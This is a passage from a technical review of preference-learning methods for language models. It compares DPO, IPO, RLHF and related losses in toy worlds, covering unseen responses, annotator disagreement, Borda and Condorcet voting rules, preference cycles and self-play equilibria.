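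Soft labels also work. If we record each win as a 90% chance of winning, DPO's optimum for a single A-against-B label gives A a probability of 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.75 at β = 2, so β affects the result again. Fisch and colleagues propose adding a second penalty, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero. With β and γ both set to 1, A's probability is 0.75.

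Azar and colleagues suspect that standard RLHF avoids the problem by accident. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularise it, which keeps the rewards finite. A tabular reward model trained to convergence on the same labels without regularisation would fail as DPO does.

However, these fixes weaken the justification that DPO gets from its derivation. Hu and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with RLHF on the true reward, both with the same weight-decay penalty on large parameters. The two policies agreed without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew stronger. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO with early stopping or weight decay has to be judged by how its loss behaves, because its optimum may no longer match RLHF's.

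### What the finite target leaves open

IPO sets a target for the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that this doesn't keep the whole policy near the reference. Suppose A beats B once, the reference is uniform over A, B and C, and τ = 0.5. The policies (0.487, 0.179, 0.333) and (0.007, 0.003, 0.990) both have zero IPO loss, but the second almost always gives C, which was never compared with anything.

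The objection is correct, and an appendix by Azar and colleagues contains nearly the same example. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the labelled pairs cover every response the reference policy can give. When Jiang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 0.648 to 0.589 after DPO and to 0.585 after IPO, so IPO preserved that skill no better than DPO. However, they used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every method, and a drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence about distance from the reference policy.

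A finite target can also be too small to reverse a bad ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy's log probability for the loser exceeds the winner's by more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the loser a higher probability. With reference probabilities of 0.1 for the winner A and 0.6 for the loser C, and τ = 0.5, C is still 2.2 times as likely as A. This is the expected effect of a strong pull towards the reference, and a small enough τ corrects the ranking.

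### Later toy comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues ran both losses on their one-parameter policy, whose reference policy has an expected utility of 1. They used 50 comparisons of B with C and five of each of the other pairs, then repeated the test with ten of each.

| | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, mostly B against C | 0.895 | 0.969 |
| Expected utility, equal counts | 1.17 | 1.03 |

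IPO does less harm than DPO on the lopsided data and helps less on the balanced data because it moved θ less. It moved θ by 0.10 each time, while DPO moved it by 0.40 and 0.43. This difference comes mostly from the choice of τ. For this policy, IPO's optimal θ is proportional to 1/τ, so dividing τ by four would give expected utilities of about 0.90 and 1.16, almost the same as DPO's.

*ShiQ* (2025) tested DPO on three responses with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, using 10,000 pairs in which the response with the higher reward always won. DPO learned the wrong policy, while three losses that use the reward values reached the known optimum. The paper attributes DPO's error to labels that don't follow Bradley-Terry, but no method could have recovered the optimum from labels that contain only the order of the rewards. IPO, which the experiment left out, would have stopped at a finite gap that doesn't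 depend on the size of the rewards.

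## Responses and prompts that the comparisons leave out

Labels that compare only A with B contain no information about C. Training still changes C's probability, because the probabilities of A, B and C have to sum to one. Almost every response a language model could give is missing from the comparisons, as C is, so it matters whether preference training moves probability towards responses that nobody has judged. Several groups have tested this in toy worlds and concluded that DPO does move probability towards them. The effect seems real, but the DPO loss explains less of it than their papers suggest.

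### What the loss permits

Xu and colleagues give a very small example, with three responses and no prompt. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The data contain one comparison, which A wins. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for A and B, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though it gives response C 90% of the time and the reference policy never gives C. Reward-model-based RLHF can't return this policy, because its closed form multiplies C's reference probability of zero by a finite number.

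Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that RLHF's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. They first show that any policy RLHF can produce from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The policy in the example, (0.1, 0, 0.9), also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot produce it.

That conclusion depends on the reference policy giving C zero probability. If C has nonzero reference probability and the labels have a finite fit, each set of rewards again corresponds to exactly one policy, so the two sets of solutions are identical.

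RLHF's solutions can be just as strange. If A beats B 73.1% of the time, rewards of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B fit the labels perfectly, and C's reward can be anything, including 5, because no label involves C. With a reward of 5 for C, reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and β = 1, the best policy gives C 98.8% of the time. The KL penalty applies in full, but the reward for C is large enough to outweigh it.

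Both methods therefore permit almost any probability for C. In practice, the outcome depends on which of these solutions training finds.

### Where training goes

In a tabular policy, response $j$ has a logit $z_j$, and its probability is $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all responses. That sum cancels when we subtract one log probability from another, so $\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$ is just $z_w - z_l$. For one labelled pair, the DPO loss depends on only two logits:

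$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w} = -g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = 0 \text{ for every other response}, \qquad g = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Here $h$ is the gap between the two log ratios, as before. Gradient descent raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected logit by the same total amount, which we can call $s$. Starting from reference probabilities $p_w$, $p_l$ and $p_u$ for the chosen, rejected and unseen responses, the policy's probabilities become proportional to

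$$p_w e^{s}, \qquad p_l e^{-s}, \qquad p_u.$$

A small increase $ds$ changes the chosen response's log probability by $(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)\,ds$, which is always positive, so the chosen response becomes more probable throughout training. The unseen response's log probability changes by $(\pi_l - \pi_w)\,ds$, so the unseen response gains probability while the rejected response is more probable than the chosen one, and loses probability after that.

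Suppose A beats B, C is unseen, and the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| $s$ | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 0.199 | 0.439 | 0.362 |
| 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.380 |
| 1.79 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 3.00 | 0.859 | 0.013 | 0.128 |
| 5.00 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.020 |

C rises at first because B starts with a lot of probability, and the softmax divides what B loses between A and C. C peaks at $p_u/(p_u + 2\sqrt{p_w p_l})$, which is 0.38 here, and then falls towards zero. If A and B had started out equally likely, C would have fallen from the beginning. In Xu and colleagues' example, C starts at zero and stays there. Even if it started at 0.001, training would move the policy away from (0.1, 0, 0.9).

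C's probability can be slow to come back down. With plain gradient descent at β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks after about 340 steps, is back to 0.3 after about 1,900, and takes about 14,000 to reach 0.15. Stopping early, which helped with unanimous labels, can therefore leave an unseen response more probable than it was before training.

Noisy labels can have the same effect without early stopping. If A beats B 73.1% of the time, training at β = 1 with exact soft labels converges at $s = 0.5$, where C has a probability of 0.362. This policy is optimal if A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 1.5. Training raises A's logit as much as it lowers B's, so it in effect assumes that C's utility is halfway between theirs. The known optimum gives C a probability of only 0.112 if its true utility is 0, and 0.718 if it is 3.

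Reward-model-based RLHF makes the same assumption in a tabular world. If the rewards start at zero, fitting them to these labels gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of −0.5, and leaves C at zero. Putting these rewards into the closed form gives the same policy that DPO reached.

### DPO and PPO in the 8-by-8 world

Xu and colleagues then tested their argument in the 8-by-8 diagonal world described earlier. DPO raised some of the unseen responses above their reference probabilities, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept them unlikely and learned the best response to each prompt. They attribute this to the KL penalty, because PPO applies it to whatever the policy generates, including responses missing from the data.

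With utilities of 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the known optimum lowers the probability of every response off the diagonal, so a rise to 0.23 for one of these is an error. The loss alone is unlikely to cause it. Suppose the policy is tabular and all eight responses to a prompt start at 1/8. Each comparison raises one logit as much as it lowers another, so the changes in the logits always sum to zero. The exponentials of numbers that sum to zero average at least one, so the softmax denominator never falls below its starting value. Since the logit of an unseen response doesn't change, its probability can never rise above 1/8.

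Adam can loosen this limit slightly because it scales the steps for each logit separately, so the changes no longer have to sum to zero. If the best response beats six others equally often, the probability of the remaining response can rise from 0.125 to 0.17 before it falls. Reaching 0.23 would still take a very uneven reference policy or something the tabular analysis leaves out, such as the shared weights in the small neural networks Xu and colleagues used.

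The objective alone also doesn't explain PPO's advantage in this world, because PPO and DPO would have given the same result in a tabular version with the same starting point. One possible explanation is that the labels for some pairs always favoured the same response. In that case, β has no lasting effect on DPO, but PPO's penalty still has an effect because PPO optimises a fixed reward model with finite rewards.

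The penalty isn't always enough. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports language-model experiments in which PPO did worse than DPO because PPO's reward model scored unfamiliar responses too highly.

### The argument from gradients

*3D-Properties* objects that Xu and colleagues examine only the end of optimisation, and it tracks the policy during training. In its toy world of 4 prompts and 10 responses, the average probability of the best responses rises at first while that of the rejected responses falls. Later in the 500 epochs, the probability of the best responses falls too, and that of the two unseen responses rises. When the chosen and rejected responses all start with a probability of 0.12, the best response peaks at about 0.6.

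The paper explains this by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{g}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{g}{\pi_l}$$

Suppose β = 0.1, the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, and training has brought the chosen response to 0.5 and the rejected one to 0.001. The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to these two probabilities are then −0.07 and 35. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative for the chosen response vanishes, and for any β below 1 the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit. According to the paper, DPO therefore gradually stops promoting the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. The chosen response can then lose probability along with the rejected one, because the two often share tokens. The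 lost probability spreads over unseen responses.

The derivatives are right, but training adjusts logits, not probabilities. Changing a logit by a given amount moves a tiny probability much less than a large one, and this cancels the division by $\pi_l$. With respect to log probabilities, the derivatives in the example are −0.035 and 0.035, and they stay equal and opposite as they shrink throughout training. In an appendix, *3D-Properties* does a similar calculation for the logits of individual tokens and finds that the gradients for chosen and rejected responses have the same scale, but it maintains that the imbalance still matters for whole responses.

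The paper also argues that reward models avoid the problem because their loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards. But a reward in RLHF corresponds to a scaled log probability in DPO, and DPO's loss also has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two log probabilities. The contrast arises because the paper takes derivatives with respect to rewards for reward models but with respect to raw probabilities for DPO.

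A tabular policy could not have produced the decline in this world. With an ideal annotator, gradient descent only raises the best response's logit and lowers every other logit or leaves it unchanged, so the best response's probability rises at every step.

In the paper's four versions of this world, each chosen or rejected response starts with a probability of 0.12 if it represents one of the model's own responses ("on-policy") and 0.02 if it doesn't ("off-policy"). The paper reports the mildest problems when both chosen and rejected responses were on-policy. However, the ten probabilities must sum to one, so starting the chosen or rejected responses at a lower probability leaves more for the two unseen responses.

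| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Left for the two unseen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 each | 0.12 each | 0.04 |
| 0.02 each | 0.12 each | 0.44 |
| 0.12 each | 0.02 each | 0.44 |
| 0.02 each | 0.02 each | 0.84 |

If all four chosen or all four rejected responses change together, the four cases differ greatly in how much probability the unseen responses have before training, which makes it hard to attribute the results to on-policy data. The tabular formulas predict that the unseen responses gain probability only in the second case. If the best response beats each of the four rejected ones equally often, the probability of the unseen responses in that case rises from 0.44 to about 0.48 and then falls. A cleaner comparison would give the unseen responses the same initial probability in every case and let some other responses absorb the difference.

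### What shared weights add

The last layer of a neural network computes each logit as

$$z_y = v_y \cdot h(x) + b_y,$$

where $h(x)$ is a list of hidden activations for the prompt, and $v_y$ and $b_y$ are the response's own output weights. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to an unseen logit is zero, so training never adjusts that response's $v_y$ or $b_y$ (unless it uses weight decay). But it does adjust the layers below. To raise the chosen response above the rejected one, it moves $h(x)$ roughly in the direction $v_w - v_l$. An unseen response whose output weights point the same way goes up too, and one whose weights point the other way goes down. In a small network with random initial weights, this is largely a matter of luck.

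A model with a single shared number can reproduce the rise and fall of a chosen response's probability. The number, θ, is the only hidden activation, and the output weights are the amounts of detail from an earlier example: 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The labels compare only B with C, and B always wins. The unseen response A starts with probability 0.02, while B and C start with 0.49 each. If training can change only θ, the probabilities are as follows.

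| θ | A (unseen) | B (chosen) | C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1.6 | 0.144 | 0.712 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.535 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.858 | 0.142 | 0.001 |

The probability of B rises to 0.71, but then most of it shifts to a response that appears in none of the labels, much as in *3D-Properties*. If a tabular policy were trained on the same labels, its probability of B would move towards 1.

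This may be a success or a failure, and the labels are identical in both cases. If the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, A is the best response, and the policy has correctly generalised from "B beats C" to "more detail is better". If the ideal answer has a moderate amount of detail, the same result is a serious mistake.

Shared weights don't always make B's probability fall. If θ starts at zero and training also adjusts the output weights of B and C at the same learning rate, B's output weight grows fast enough that B's probability rises throughout training. So the example shows how shared weights can cause a decline, but not that they did so in the published experiments. *3D-Properties* doesn't report the tabular run that would test this.

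Suppose two responses begin with the same word and then diverge, and the policy has a separate set of logits for every possible beginning. The probability of the shared word appears in both log ratios and cancels, so training doesn't change it. Where the responses diverge, training raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. After that, the responses use different logits because their beginnings differ, so training raises the probability of each remaining token in the chosen response. The whole chosen response therefore becomes more probable, however many tokens it shares with the rejected one. Shared tokens can make the chosen response less probable only if the network also shares weights between different contexts, as language models do.

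### Four losses compared

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also blame the loss for giving too much weight to rejected responses. They compared DPO with three alternatives in a world of four prompts and four responses each. The policy was a two-layer network with 32 hidden units, and its random starting weights defined the reference policy. For each prompt, they picked one pair at random and made one response the winner, which left two responses unseen. (An appendix instead describes two chosen and two rejected responses per prompt. Unless these overlapped, none would have been unseen, so the main text is presumably right.)

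The alternatives change the DPO loss in different ways.

- DPOP (DPO-Positive) subtracts a penalty from the gap inside the logistic function whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability.
- DPO+NLL adds $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the loss for simply imitating the chosen response. (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood.)
- BDPO (Bounded DPO), their own proposal, replaces the rejected response's probability $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with the mixture $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$.

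The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so pushing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the only policy that minimises the BDPO loss is one that always gives the chosen response. They also prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response's probability never drops below $1-\lambda$ times its starting value. With their default of λ = 0.5, the bound still allows it to halve.

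In the experiment, DPO and DPOP failed to suppress some unseen responses, particularly for prompts 1 and 3. In some of DPO's learning curves, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall toward zero. DPOP barely changed the probability of the chosen response to prompt 1. DPO+NLL and BDPO raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and lowered those of the others.

DPO and DPOP would have given identical results with a tabular policy. With one pair per prompt, the chosen probability in such a policy never falls below its starting value, so DPOP's penalty never applies. Any difference between the two methods in this world therefore suggests an effect of the network's shared weights. The problem also appeared for only some prompts, which is consistent with an effect that depends on random starting weights.

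DPO+NLL and BDPO act on unseen responses directly. The NLL term lowers each unseen response's logit at a rate of α times that response's probability. In the example that started at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, C's probability peaks at about 0.30 instead of 0.38 when β = 0.1 and α = 1. But the NLL term dominates the loss at these settings, where, as Cho and colleagues point out, its gradient with respect to the chosen response's log probability is at least ten times DPO's. BDPO's gradient starts as a mixture of DPO's and imitation's, and becomes pure imitation of the chosen response as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

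*3D-Properties* proposes two remedies that work in a similar way. One is the same NLL term, and the other is Flex-DPO, which uses a larger β for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Because the two values differ, the policy's normalising sum no longer cancels, and the remainder pushes down the unseen logits. This push is fairly weak with the paper's values for mathematics problems, which are 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one.

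All of these remedies assume that unseen responses are bad. Cho and colleagues state that the right answer in their world is to give the chosen response every time, but they picked the winners at random and didn't assign utilities, so an unseen response could just as well be the best one. The world of A, B and C, with a uniform reference and β = 1, shows the effect of this assumption. The data contain exact soft labels for A against B, with A winning 73.1% of the time, and C is unseen. The last two columns give the penalised objective for a bad C and a good C.

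| Method | A | B | C | Score if C has utility 0 | Score if C has utility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 1.121 | 2.042 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 1.215 | 1.215 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 0 | 1.210 | 1.210 |
| Known optimum | – | – | – | 1.309 | 2.309 |

Suppressing C helps if C is bad, but if C is good, DPO+NLL and BDPO end up far below the untrained policy. DPO improves on the reference in both cases, though only a little when C is good.

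Suppressing unseen responses may still be better for a language model, since most strings of text are bad answers to any given question. But a well-trained reference policy already gives most of those strings very little probability. The unseen responses with substantial probability are the ones the model learned as good answers before preference training, and eliminating them could make its output worse.

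### Prompts without labels

The data can also leave out whole prompts. With either method, a tabular policy stays equal to the reference policy on these prompts, so improving on it requires features that they share with prompts in the data.

PPO can also train on prompts without labels, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage. The best method in *Policy Optimization in RLHF* trained on such prompts too.

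The earlier example with utilities $d\,(t - 1)$, where $d$ is the detail in the response and $t$ the detail that the prompt calls for, shows when extra prompts can help. Its labels cover prompts 1 and 2, where more detail is better, but not prompt 3, where less is better. If the policy has the same features as the reward model, DPO also gets prompt 3 right, and extra prompts don't help.

Now suppose the policy, unlike the reward model, can't use $t$, so its logits are $\theta d$ for every prompt. Suppose 80% of users' queries are prompt 3 and each of the other prompts accounts for 10%, so more detail is harmful on average. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the results are as follows.

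| Training | θ | Expected utility in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.50 |
| DPO on labelled prompts | 1.37 | −0.86 |
| RLHF on labelled prompts only | 1.50 | −0.87 |
| RLHF on all prompts, in proportion to use | −0.50 | −0.34 |

The improvement comes from using the reward model on prompt 3, where it correctly predicts that less detail is better. A separate reward model doesn't help by itself, since RLHF on the labelled prompts alone does slightly worse than DPO. If the reward model had learned only that more detail is better, training on the extra prompts would have reinforced the mistake.

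### Caution in proportion to the data

A policy could also be cautious about responses that lack labels without ruling them all out. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step method of this kind, called Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO).

1. Split the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and train a DPO-style policy on each one, aiming for slightly smaller gaps than the labels suggest.
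2. Turn each policy's log ratios into estimates of utility, measured relative to the average over responses in the other subsets.
3. Give each response the lowest of its $L$ estimates and put these into the closed form.

A response gets a high probability only if all the policies rate it well. If one subset contains several lucky wins for a mediocre response, the others will probably keep its estimate low. The closed form is impractical for language models, so PEPO can instead draw responses from one of the policies and randomly reject some of them. This takes longer when the policies disagree.

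The paper's main theorem covers tabular policies and Bradley-Terry labels. It compares PEPO with any other policy $\pi^*$ and bounds how far PEPO's penalised objective can fall short. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$:

$$C^* = \sum_{x} \nu(x) \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the compared responses came from. $C^*$ is large if $\pi^*$ often gives a response that is rare in the data. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, if we ignore several other factors. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest such coefficient over all policies, including bad ones.

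For the known optimum in the world of A, B and C at β = 1, the coefficients are:

| Shares of A, B and C in the data | Coefficient for the known optimum | Largest coefficient for any policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 44 | 100 |

If the worst response, C, is rare, DPO's guarantee gets much weaker but PEPO's hardly changes. If the best response, A, is rare, PEPO needs about 24 times as many comparisons for the same bound. If A never appears, $C^*$ is infinite, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that PEPO will come close to the known optimum.

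Other methods have guarantees based on the coverage of a single policy, including DPO+NLL and χ²PO, which penalises large departures from the reference policy more heavily than KL does. But Barla and colleagues point out that these methods rely on knowing the distribution of the data, or at least a policy close to it. Developers often know neither, because they train on responses written by other companies' models.

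Barla and colleagues tested the difference with three responses whose average rewards were 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, both χ²PO and PEPO beat DPO. They then made the reference policy give one of the worse responses 99.95% of the time. χ²PO failed because it treated the best response's low reference probability as a sign that the data contained little information about it. DPO also failed, but PEPO found the best response given enough data. With β set to 0.001, the reference policy had almost no effect on the right answer, so the experiment isolates how each method estimates uncertainty.

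The other factors in the bound matter a great deal outside toy worlds. Two of them, the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, make the bound useless for free text. Another grows exponentially with the range of utilities. For 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem also requires an ensemble of 32 policies, but in the paper's experiment with 20 responses, PEPO learned fastest with three. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have this kind of guarantee for more general policies without information about where the data came from.

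Responses that never appear in the data seem to be a problem even for the tabular theorem. Suppose the data compare only A with B, each making up half the responses, and every policy in the ensemble starts from a uniform reference. Training leaves C's logit unchanged in every policy, so their estimates for C are identical and taking the lowest has no effect. With unlimited labels at β = 1, PEPO then returns the same policy as DPO, (0.506, 0.186, 0.307). If C has a utility of 0, this policy scores 1.121, while one that gives A 73.1% of the time and B otherwise scores 1.215. The data cover the second policy well, with a coefficient of 1.2, so the theorem implies that the difference should shrink to zero. The problem is probably that many policies fit each subset equally well and differ only in the probability they give C. The guarantee seems to need a rule for choosing among them, such as giving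 each unseen response the lowest value allowed. But with such a rule, PEPO would suppress a good unseen response just as DPO+NLL and BDPO do.

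## Preferences that no single utility explains

Every world so far had a single utility table, so all annotators wanted the same thing and their labels differed only through error. If annotators want different things, there may be no single table that reproduces their labels. Such worlds are easy to build, but it is harder to say what the trained policy should have learned, because the known optimum comes from the table.

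### Two groups of annotators

In one toy world, 60% of annotators have utilities of (4, 2, 0) for A, B and C, and the other 40% have utilities of (0, 2, 4). Each label comes from a randomly drawn annotator, and the winner is sampled from a Bradley-Terry model with that annotator's utilities. *MiCRo* (2025) also models real preference data as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, with weights that can depend on the prompt.

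Each annotator follows Bradley-Terry, but their pooled preferences don't. A beats B with probability 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−2) = 0.576, and B beats C with the same probability. From these two probabilities, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.649, but the true probability is 0.596.

A quick check for this works on any table of win rates. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Here the product is 1.85, but the actual odds are 1.48. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that a Bradley-Terry model fits if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers.

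They also show that this holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate distributions, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. If somebody instead writes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the draws aren't independent and the model may be wrong.

### What the fit recovers

Training returns a utility table even when none fits the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it is the table whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

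In the two-group world with equal counts, the best fit puts neighbouring responses 0.233 apart. It predicts a probability of 0.558 that A is preferred to B and 0.615 that A is preferred to C, and its predictions are wrong for every pair. Without comparisons between A and C, the gap between neighbouring responses grows to 0.307. The choice of pairs therefore changes where a tabular policy ends up, which it didn't do with a single utility table and unlimited labels.

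Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 items and a small neural network. They built two sets of win rates with the same best-fitting scores, one that follows Bradley-Terry and one that doesn't. As the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1 for both sets. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but only to 6.6 for the second. A low error in the scores therefore doesn't show that the model accurately predicts the annotators' preferences.

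### Strong and weak preferences

Now suppose there are only two responses, and 60% of annotators prefer A by 3 units of utility while 40% prefer B by 10. A wins 57% of comparisons, because each annotator counts about equally however much they care. But B's average utility is 2.2 higher. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, DPO gives A a probability of 0.57, while the optimal policy for average utility gives it 0.10.

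This problem isn't specific to DPO. If every annotator preferred A by 0.288, A would also win 57% of the time, but it would then have the higher average utility. The two populations produce identical labels, so no method can tell them apart. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) explains that the problem arises for any noise model in which the win rate isn't a linear function of the utility gap.

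Asking each annotator twice would help distinguish the mixed population from the uniform one, if the errors in the two answers are independent. The two answers agree 95% of the time in the mixed population and 51% in the uniform one. The higher agreement reveals that there are two camps, but not much about how strongly the second camp feels. People who prefer B by 10 pick A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and people who prefer it by 20 practically never do, so a realistic dataset would look the same for both.

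### The voting rule inside DPO

When annotators have different preferences, fitting a utility table amounts to combining their votes. A tabular Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rates, as in the earlier bandit with four responses. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Borda rule, a classic voting rule that scores each response by its chance of beating a random response from the data.

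*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) applies this to DPO, whose log ratios have the same order as the Borda scores. IPO's objective uses the Borda score directly, as the average win rate $g(y)$.

The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and all annotators always choose the response they rank higher in each pair.

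| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others by a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, because it beats C every time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11.

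If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, DPO and IPO both rank B first when C makes up more than 20% of the draws, and A first when it makes up less. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every world that has one. For each such world, some distribution does, but choosing it requires knowing something about the win rates in advance.

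Paraphrases can have the same effect. If the data contain four copies of A and one each of B and C, C's share falls to one sixth and A moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

Chen and colleagues also find that sampling can't reverse the order when the ranking is what they call strongly transitive. This means that whenever X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. All Bradley-Terry worlds are strongly transitive, and so is the world with utilities (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4). The example above isn't, because B always beats C but A beats C only 60% of the time.

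Under IPO, sampling still affects the gaps in a strongly transitive world. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the average win rates of neighbouring responses differ by 0.204 under uniform sampling. If A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the draws, the gap between A and B grows to 0.223 and the gap between B and C shrinks to 0.182. Under DPO, the gaps would stay the same.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, the labels then always favor A over B and C, and B over C. This ranks A first, consistent with majority rule, but DPO has no finite optimum because no pair has labels in both directions.

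### Cycles

Groups can also disagree in a way that leaves no majority winner. Take three equal groups with utilities of (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4). Each annotator has a consistent ranking, yet the population prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.593. One can also write the cycle down directly, with a larger margin:

| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
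|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same utility, as it did for the accidental cycle of three labels. DPO and RLHF with a reward model therefore both return the reference policy for any β.

Uneven sampling can produce a ranking that the preferences themselves don't contain. If A makes up half the draws, and B and C a quarter each, C does best because it is often compared with A, which it usually beats. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, DPO then gives C a probability of 0.92. A policy that always answers B would beat this one 71% of the time.

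An alternative is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

This treats training as a game between two policies, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium, also known as the von Neumann winner or, in social choice theory, a maximal lottery. When there is a Condorcet winner, the solution always gives that response. In the cycle above, it gives each response a third of the time.

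This target differs more clearly from DPO's in a lopsided cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. With equal counts and β = 0.1, DPO's policy picks A 98% of the time because A beats B so often, and a policy that always picks C beats it 60% of the time.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) scores policies by their duality gap. In this game, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds one half, so it is 0 at the equilibrium and about 0.2 for DPO's policy. Like regret, it can be computed without sampling in a finite world. It is enough to check each opponent that always gives the same response, because no mixture of these opponents can do better than the best one.

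### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approach the equilibrium by having the policy compete against its own previous version. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

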